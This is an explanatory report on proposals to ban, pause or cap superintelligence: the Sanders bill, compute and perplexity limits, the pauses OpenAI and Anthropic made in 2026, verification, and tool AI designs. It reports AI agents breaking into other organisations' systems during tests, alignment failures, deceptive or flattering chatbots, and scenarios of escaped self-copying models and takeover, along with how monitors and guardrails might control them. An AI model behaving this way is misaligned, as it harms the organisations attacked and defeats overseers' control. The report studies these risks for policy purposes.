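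In the same month, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill. It is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely become law without the government's help.

### How a fixed limit loosens

A limit on training compute is attractive because a developer knows before it starts whether it will cross the line. The weakness is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If the compute needed falls by a factor of $a$ each year, a capability that takes $C_0$ operations now will take, after $t$ years,

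$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{a^{t}}$$

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of $a$ ranging from 3 to 60. The table starts from a model that needs 10²⁵ operations today.

| Years from now | Operations needed, falling 3 times a year | Operations needed, falling 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²¹ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

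Suppose an advanced chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Training today's model would then take 10,000 chips about a month. Three years later, at the slower rate, 100 chips could train its equivalent in three and a half months, and the developer would be far below the limit. At the faster rate, a single chip could do it in a day and a half. Hardly anyone expects the faster rate to continue for three years, but the gap between these results shows how poorly anyone can predict when a given limit will stop working.

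Models at the present limit aren't superintelligent, so the loosening is harmless at first. It becomes dangerous once developers can build a superintelligence within the limit. If building one would take 10²⁸ operations with current methods, threefold progress each year would reduce that to 10²⁵ in a little over six years.

Lowering the limit enough each year can prevent this. To keep up with threefold annual progress, officials would have to cut the limit by two thirds each year, to 3.3 × 10²⁴ and then 1.1 × 10²⁴. Each cut would subject more small companies and universities to the limit, and they would object because they had never thought of themselves as frontier developers. Officials would also have to estimate the rate of progress, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of 20. The pause might slow progress somewhat, because researchers test many new methods on large models.

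### Whether the law can define the crime

Critics of the bill say nobody can tell where advanced AI ends and superintelligence begins. Lawmakers could define the implantation of a cloned embryo in a sentence, but "most domains" doesn't specify which domains count or whether the standard is an average person or the best specialist. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when improvement across many tasks became unacceptable. Developers can't be sure what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, and by then they may have committed the crime. The second definition is even harder to apply because nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government.

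American law already punishes people under vague standards. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts "in restraint of trade", a phrase that could describe almost any contract. Courts worked out its meaning over decades, and executives still go to prison for violating the Act. The recklessness requirement would also protect a developer who took reasonable care but was surprised by the result.

But the courts clarified the Sherman Act by deciding thousands of cases, and a law against superintelligence might fail only once before it was too late to clarify it. The vague definition can therefore serve as a warning and a ground for punishment, but in practice the clearer rules (the compute limit and the approval of plans) would have to prevent superintelligence from being built.

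### What a ban would cost

Superintelligence might cure diseases that people cannot, so delaying it could lead to deaths it would have prevented. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, or about 0.7 per cent. If a superintelligence would end all these deaths as soon as it existed, which is the assumption most favourable to speed, a year's delay would mean that about 0.7 per cent of the people now alive would die. Even if only people now alive are counted, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Many AI researchers put the total risk well above that, though a year's delay might remove only a small part of it.

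This argument supports a pause much better than a permanent ban. A ban lasting centuries would deny the benefits to every later generation, even though the risk might fall a great deal as people learned to control such systems. The *Statement on Superintelligence* allows for this with its two conditions. The bill has no such conditions, and Landes notes that Congress would have to act again to reverse the ban. That could take much longer than learning to control the systems.

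People would give up fewer benefits if a ban on superintelligence still allowed other kinds of AI. Casar told reporters that he was excited about medical breakthroughs and that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Narrow programs built for one scientific task could do some of the work people hope for from a superintelligence.

Delay could also be wasted. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would let chips and ideas accumulate, so AI abilities would jump when it ended, and that safety researchers learn most from working with the strongest models. Both are reasonable objections to a short pause with no plan for using the time. They are weaker against a pause that lasts until a regulator is ready, although a regulator could be ready long before anyone knew how to make a superintelligence safe.

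### Rivalry with China

American politicians mostly object that China would keep developing superintelligence. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said the day before Sanders introduced the bill, adding that the United States led China "by a lot". Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. On that estimate, a one-year American halt would eliminate the lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. They might slow down, because they learn a good deal from American models and published research.

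Whether a race makes sense depends on whether the winner can control what it builds. Let $q$ be the chance that a country keeps control of its superintelligence, $V$ what it gains if it does, and $L$ what it loses if it doesn't. If its rival has already stopped, building is worthwhile only when

$$qV > (1-q)L \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{L}{V+L}$$

If the loss would be ten times as large as the gain, $q$ must exceed 91 per cent. A leader who thought control less likely than that would want to stop as long as the other side stopped too. Trump's remark assumes that superintelligence can be controlled, so he and Sanders disagree about that at least as much as about China. The formula changes if the rival has not stopped, because a country that stops alone still faces the rival's superintelligence. Even cautious leaders will therefore keep building unless they can see that the other side has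 stopped.

The Chinese government already controls AI more tightly than the American government does, but for different reasons. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow national rules on its content, which must reflect "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material. These rules can delay a chatbot's release, but they don't apply to research or internal systems that the public can't use, where a superintelligence would probably first appear.

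Concern about loss of control has also appeared in China. A voluntary national governance framework of September 2025 lists it among the risks of AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, proposed that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. But the government's "AI Plus" plan aims to spread AI through nearly the whole economy by 2030, and the chief executive of Alibaba named superintelligence as his company's goal in September 2025. China's leaders could probably stop such a project faster than Congress could stop OpenAI. In 2020, for example, regulators halted the share sale of the finance company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. But China's leaders have given no sign that they would use that power to limit how capable AI becomes.

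The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called an AI dialogue in its statement. The next exchange was due by November. The channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway program for an attack, and the officials who run it may learn to trust each other a little. But neither government agreed to limit anything. Sanders had urged Trump to discuss a ban with Xi, and Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, had asked for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

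### The Soviet breach of the bioweapons treaty

Khanna's request for inspections reflects a lesson from germ warfare. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop or keep such weapons, and signed it in 1972. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Biopreparat and the army's own institutes came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

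In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, about 20 years after it began.

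The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating as well, although President Nixon had closed the American weapons programme. Without verification, the treaty neither exposed Soviet cheating nor convinced those involved that the United States was complying.

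A superintelligence treaty without inspections, like the Biological Weapons Convention, would be worse than no treaty for a country that complied, because a country that cheated could develop superintelligence without competition. Cheats would also have more to gain than they do from biological weapons, which can infect the army using them. But biological weapons can be made in a building that passes for a drug factory, whereas training a frontier model still takes a large data centre, which inspectors could look for as they looked for missiles. Under the START treaties on nuclear arms, Americans and Russians let each other's inspectors into some of their most secret sites despite deep mistrust. A finished model, however, is even easier to hide than a flask of anthrax.

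### What enforcement would involve

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes monitoring that could support an international limit. States would move every large cluster of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could watch. Devices on the chips would show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one, which would stay legal. Governments would count new chips as they left the factory. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because such research would loosen the limit, as in the table above. Barnett thinks that without these restrictions a halt could hold for only a few months.

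Many people will find the controls on research the hardest part to accept. Officials would have to know who the leading researchers were and interview them regularly about their work. If developers learned to train a model across many small clusters linked by the internet, governments might use their intelligence agencies or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. A 2025 draft treaty from Barnett's institute would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, including equipment that many universities own.

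Few people would be affected at the start, because a few companies own most of the chips and few researchers can advance the frontier. Watching a few hundred buildings and a few thousand specialists would intrude on privacy far less than watching every home computer. But this reply to the privacy objection weakens each year as training gets cheaper, and the case for acting early rests on the same trend as the objection.

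### How governments could lose the option

Even people who don't want a ban now may want to be able to impose one later. Barnett lists 15 developments that could take that ability away and judges how easily governments could reverse each.

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Owners defeat the monitoring | Nobody can find existing chips; nobody can track new production | – |
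| Training limits | – | Training spreads over many small clusters; controls on research fail | Algorithms improve; new methods need far less training compute |
| Dangerous models | – | – | A developer trains one; someone releases one; one runs and copies itself without human help |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats against violators are not credible | Society depends on AI; power spreads to more countries or they go to war | – |

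Politicians can undo three of the five political setbacks, but nobody can undo the discovery of a better algorithm. A government that waits for public opinion to turn may therefore have enough votes to pass a ban but no longer have the means to enforce it.

Control over a dangerous model drops most sharply when its developer finishes training it, even if the developer never releases it. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the trained model takes only a few. The files of the largest freely available models total about a terabyte, small enough for a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different machines. A company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove to a rival government that it had done so. The Sanders bill would require its new department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but according to Barnett, nobody yet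 knows how to verify that destruction.

If such a model escaped and could copy itself from server to server, governments would have only desperate measures left. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered shutting down the global internet, or setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics on the ground. Even the pulses might fail, because some data centres are shielded.

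He recommends steps that fall well short of a halt. Governments would find out where the chips are, require new ones to report their location, and stop chip-making machinery from spreading to countries unlikely to accept inspections. They would encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, make developers report on their models' abilities, and start exchanging information with China.

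Barnett describes the costs as relatively small but doesn't estimate them. Renting instead of owning would make small companies and universities depend on a few cloud providers, and many critics of AI already fear that kind of concentration of power. He also concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. The same argument could have been made in 2023 and could still be made in 2030, so it can't settle when a measure is justified. It is most persuasive for measures with other uses. Governments already want to know where advanced chips go because they restrict exports, so a register of chips would be useful even without a ban.

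## Pauses and limits proposed by the AI companies

The Sanders bill would force AI companies to stop some of their work. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily stopped some of theirs several times in 2026, and by the end of November both wanted limits that would also bind their competitors.

### Why a company loses by slowing alone

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table scores the results from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first. The numbers are invented for illustration.

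| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both companies would rather slow down together than race together. But each scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 each. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each gains by breaking it. A law that took 2 points from any company that raced would make slowing down the better choice in every case.

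Like a country in the same position, a company that doubted it could control what it built would have less to gain from winning. If racing alone were worth only 2, each company would want to slow down as long as it could see the other doing the same. Inspectors might then be enough, without penalties. OpenAI writes as if it were in this position, complaining in *People must remain in control of the future* of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

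A company that slows down alone may also lose less than the table suggests. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that careful companies attract better staff. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices.

### From February to September

In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change is consistent with the table, since a company without a lead has the most to lose by slowing alone.

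In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". That summer several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August both companies halted some of their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

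In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, borrowed the letter's phrase and called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for this because AI was speeding up its own development and because he feared that a swarm of disobedient agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach safety researchers much. He argued that even an extra year or two of study could now greatly reduce the danger.

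Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted every frontier developer to take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. Some banks already host supervisors in this way. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not stop a company from building a superintelligence for its own use.

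Amodei warned that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult. The Sherman Act bans contracts in restraint of trade, and that ban could apply to competitors who agreed to develop their products more slowly. The newsletter writer Zvi says in *AI #188* that the White House accord gave the companies the go-ahead to meet and agree on safety standards, but an accord can't change the Act.

In late September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi attributes that decision to alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that it presented as nearly as good as Astra.

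### OpenAI's proposed limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had been calling for voluntary slowdowns since early September. On 22 November he proposed a way to measure what the companies would be limiting. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asks developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before going beyond it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it gives every possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity is

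$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is $e^L$. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. Then $L$ is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 0.22)/4, or about 0.75, and the perplexity is about 2.1. The model is roughly as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have an $L$ of 0.

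Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores. The perplexities in the table assume that he used natural logarithms, as in the formula.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Pachocki expects major new abilities but can't say which |

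Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on perplexity would not loosen as training became more efficient, because it would still stop developers at the same quality of prediction. A developer can also measure perplexity during training and stop before reaching the limit.

Log-perplexity is harder to compare between companies. Suppose two companies' models each give a sentence a total probability of 1 in 16, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into four. Their log-perplexities are 1.39 and 0.69, although they predicted the sentence equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference, but the choice of test text would still matter. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, as The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) points out, so competitors can't repeat the test unless OpenAI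 shares the code. Any company could use a public text, but a model may have seen it in training and would then score too well. Microsoft's head of AI has also said that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model capable. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly improves its abilities but doesn't change the score. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in between. Pachocki acknowledges this and wants other measurements used alongside perplexity.

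He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply. His example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal leaves open how to measure such a milestone and who would verify it.

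OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company on 30 November. It proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques improved or people became more capable. It argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly obedient system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, but still expects to build it. Its limits would allow a superintelligence to exceed people to some degree, which the Sanders bill would forbid.

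### Anthropic's delay and the law it wants

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. He calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

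Anthropic has pushed its next AI model to January and will delay it further if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. Meanwhile, it is moving more than 100 employees to safety work, in addition to dozens it had already moved, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Small-scale research continues. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. That pause has little effect at first, because Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 earlier in the month.

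Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it cannot use the model in research to make future models more capable, though safety research can go ahead. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with no human involvement.

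A wait of this kind would matter much more if AI research were automated. If each model could design and train its successor in a week, a company could go through 52 generations in a year. A 14-day wait between generations would reduce that to about 17, and a 90-day wait to fewer than four. At present, people do much of the work and new generations are months apart, so a 14-day wait makes little difference. Older models can also continue the research during the wait.

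The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei wants Congress to adopt, all described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Developers would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it and again before using or selling it. A government agency or licensed outside bodies would test models, and officials could block those with unacceptable risks. Evaluators would work inside each company. Officials could also stop any model whose safety and security had fallen behind its abilities. States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a careless company could still be liable for damage even if it obeyed the federal law.

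These powers overlap with those in the Sanders bill, but Amodei's principles would generally let a developer continue unless officials stopped it. Under the bill's pause, developers would have to stop until officials approved their plans.

### What the companies stand to gain

Both companies say they fear losing control of the technology, and their agents' behaviour that summer gave them good reason to. They also had reason to fear the public, which was voting against data centres and telling pollsters that AI was moving too fast, and voluntary limits might discourage harsher ones.

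Fear of legal liability may have contributed to these proposals. A company that has warned of catastrophe and then skips a precaution will find it hard to defend itself in court, and Zvi, in *AI #195*, mentions a lawsuit that aims to stop AI companies' work altogether. But Amodei asks Congress to keep companies liable even when they have followed the rules, which he would be unlikely to do if he mainly wanted legal protection.

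According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, some critics called Amodei's September essay marketing for Anthropic's coming share sale. A warning that AI is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. The sale took place on 19 November and raised $81 billion, so the delay, announced 11 days later, came too late to attract those buyers. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been responding to something else in the essay that announced the delay, such as Amodei's account of replacing outside software with programs that Claude helped to write, which caused shares in several software companies to fall. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors objected to the delay.

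Limits could also protect the leading AI companies from competition. David Sacks alleged this when he accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, makes much the same charge. Le Pogam also thinks Anthropic's Dario Amodei has given no thought to controlling the officials who would have the power to switch AI off. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage.

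The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a federal law that Anthropic proposed in June. The law would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either AI revenue above $500 million or yearly research spending above $1 billion. This would spare most start-ups, but a rich challenger would probably pass the thresholds before it caught up with the leaders. Still, a company that only wanted to hold back its competitors would not delay its own model first. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

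Fear and public pressure seem to best explain why the companies acted in 2026, and self-interest helps explain why they want limits that apply to everyone. OpenAI's critics can point out that its president gave millions to a super PAC that wants light regulation.

Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts they could be enforced. A company can write a risk report that technically complies with the law but hides important information, and a test achieves little if failing it has no consequences. Amodei partly agrees, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. OpenAI responds that shared standards would stop cautious companies from falling behind.

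Zvi also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant company and country joined it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A pause that included those states would remove that objection, but he also wants AI's benefits and believes that companies can build it safely. If he would reject even a universal pause for those reasons, better inspections won't change his mind.

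### How long the pauses lasted and who could check

The biologists' moratorium of 1974 covered every laboratory, whereas each company in 2026 decided for itself what to stop and when to start again.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models it planned to release | Two weeks in August | Little beyond its announcement |
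| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Little beyond its announcement |
| Anthropic | Riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks in summer | Little beyond its announcement |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | From late September; at least some work had resumed by 19 November | Little until it released a new model |
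| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra took its place within eight weeks | Whether the model was on sale |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Embedded evaluators could check, if they have enough access |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November, with no end date | Whether new models are on sale |

Training runs are harder for outsiders to observe than product releases because they take place inside the company, but outsiders can learn a good deal if the company gives them access. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast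 as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before.

Evaluators with that kind of access could probably tell whether a large pretraining run had begun, because it would occupy thousands of chips for weeks. But Zvi reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given its evaluators the full employee-like access it promised, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets. Until a law like the one Amodei proposes is passed, a company can also ask evaluators to leave if it dislikes their findings.

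## Building controllable tools instead of superintelligence

The limits OpenAI proposed in November would stop developers partway along their current path. Others want developers to build something different, usually called tool AI, which does bounded tasks under human direction. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the idea to a 2011 discussion involving Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

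Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the route itself. Karnofsky thought a very capable AI could work like Google Maps and would then have no motive to trick anyone. If he was right, tools could reduce what people would give up under a prohibition, much as reprogrammed stem cells reduced the need for embryos.

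### Aguirre's plan to keep three properties apart

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, sets out one of the most detailed plans in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the worst dangers arise when a system combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system carries out long tasks with little supervision. A general one handles many kinds of task, including some it was not trained for. An intelligent one matches human experts at whatever it does best.

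Aguirre would let developers build systems that lack at least one of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but neither general nor, in this sense, intelligent. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is intelligent but does only one job. A highly intelligent system that only answers questions needs a person to act on its answers, and an autonomous system that is expert in one field can't plan much outside it.

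He wants hard caps on computing as a backstop. No developer could use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, a hundred times the threshold in the Sanders bill. If a large model wrote the training data for a small one, the small model's total would include the operations used to train the large one. No system could run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, a speed that by his figures would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The speed cap matters because a developer can also get more from a finished model by running it faster or in many copies. Chips could enforce both caps by requiring regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing.

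Aguirre would also impose strict liability on developers of systems with all three properties. They would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful, whereas victims normally have to show that a company was at fault. A victim could recover the full amount from any company responsible, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Ordinary liability would apply if the developer showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive, used at most a tenth of the computing caps, or came with strong guarantees of safety. Companies would therefore have a financial reason to leave out at least one of the three properties.

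Regulation would follow in five tiers. A safety case is a documented argument that the risk from a system is acceptably low.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirements | No requirements |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the government | Approved safety case and independent audits |
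| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above either computing cap | Forbidden until countries agree to raise the cap | Forbidden until countries agree to raise the cap |

The OpenAI agents that hacked another company in the summer of 2026 would probably belong in RT-3, so the plan would now restrict existing products. Aguirre accepts that people would wait longer for some cures, which he considers a real drawback. He also concedes that greatly increasing one property tends to increase the others, so developers may struggle to build a system that is brilliant and general but can't easily become autonomous.

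### Services, scientists and humanist superintelligence

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed what he called comprehensive AI services. He expected AI to develop as a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. One service might design a circuit and another test it. Together they could do anything people wanted from a superintelligence, including creating new services, without any single system pursuing its own goals across all of them. This was as much a forecast as a plan, and it would not prevent somebody from connecting the services to make an agent.

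Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI" would be general and intelligent but not autonomous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. One generates theories that might explain the data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

Today's chatbots learn to imitate people and then to win their approval, which may also teach them to flatter or deceive. A Scientist AI would treat the same texts as evidence about the world. If a drug company writes that its pill is safe, the system would learn that the company made the claim, and then estimate whether it is true. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, explains that training would never reward the system for the consequences of its answers. Otherwise, a system that forecasts elections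 could learn to publish forecasts that cause the results they predict.

Scientists could use such a system in their own research or to study how to build safer AI. It could also act as a guardrail, estimating the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high. Choosing the limit is harder than it looks. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and the agent takes a million independent actions just under that limit. The chance of at least one disaster is

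$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^{6}} \approx 63\%$$

so the guardrail would have to count actions as well as judge them.

A guardrail must also understand what the agent is doing. Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which would require training on the scale of frontier models. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That is well under 1 per cent of what Anthropic raised in its share sale two months later. LawZero's paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that, under certain conditions, its training method is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system, but LawZero is still developing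 the system.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft offers the loosest of these designs. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he wants AI that tends to specialise in one domain, has limited autonomy and stays subordinate to people. It would diagnose diseases and help design better batteries. But he also promises everyone an AI companion that gets things done for them, which sounds both general and autonomous. He sets no numerical limits and names no outside body to check that Microsoft keeps to the plan.

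Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI capped the size of the models Microsoft could train. Once that restriction ended, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the company says it will accept less capability to keep people in control. Suleyman admits that less safe systems may develop faster, which would put a company that slows down alone at a disadvantage.

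### Finding a drug with a tool or an agent

The search for a new antibiotic shows what people would give up by using a tool instead of an agent. In 2020 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a model they had trained on about 2,300 molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped a common bacterium from growing. The model scored about 6,000 existing compounds. The researchers tested the most promising ones in the laboratory and found halicin, which cured infected mice.

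A general agent instructed to "find a drug for this infection" could read the literature, decide which part of the bacterium to attack, write its own screening software, order chemicals and run a robotic laboratory.

| | Narrow tool | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Ranks molecules for a purpose that people have chosen | Can also choose the purpose, plan experiments and change approach when they fail |
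| Oversight | A chemist sees every candidate before anyone makes it | People see the instruction and the result, with perhaps thousands of steps in between |
| Risk | It misjudges unfamiliar molecules, or someone uses it to design poisons | The same risks, and it may break into a database or order something dangerous to reach its goal |

Suppose it normally takes four years to find and prepare a drug and six more to test it on patients and get it approved. A tool that cuts the first stage to two years would reduce the total to eight years, and an agent that cuts it to six months would reduce the total to six and a half. The agent's extra 18 months of savings could matter a great deal to patients, but most of the time would still go on testing and approval.

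An agent would have a larger advantage if it chose better drugs to test. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so doubling the success rate would halve the number of trials per approved drug. But this requires better prediction, which a Scientist AI could in principle provide without acting on its own.

Tools can be dangerous too. In 2022 scientists at the American company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported that they had reversed a setting in their drug-design software so that it searched for toxic molecules. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Aguirre would therefore put an expert system for virology in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive.

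### Why tools tend to become agents

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that tool AI would lose to agents on two counts. Agents earn more because people want a task done, and advice leaves them with work to do. People also slow down the machines they supervise. If a machine does a share $f$ of a job and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/k}$$

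If a human check takes up half the time a task needs, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. A company that removes the human avoids this limit. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess, teams of people and programs once beat programs alone, but Gwern says that by around 2007 the human partners' mistakes were increasingly deciding games.

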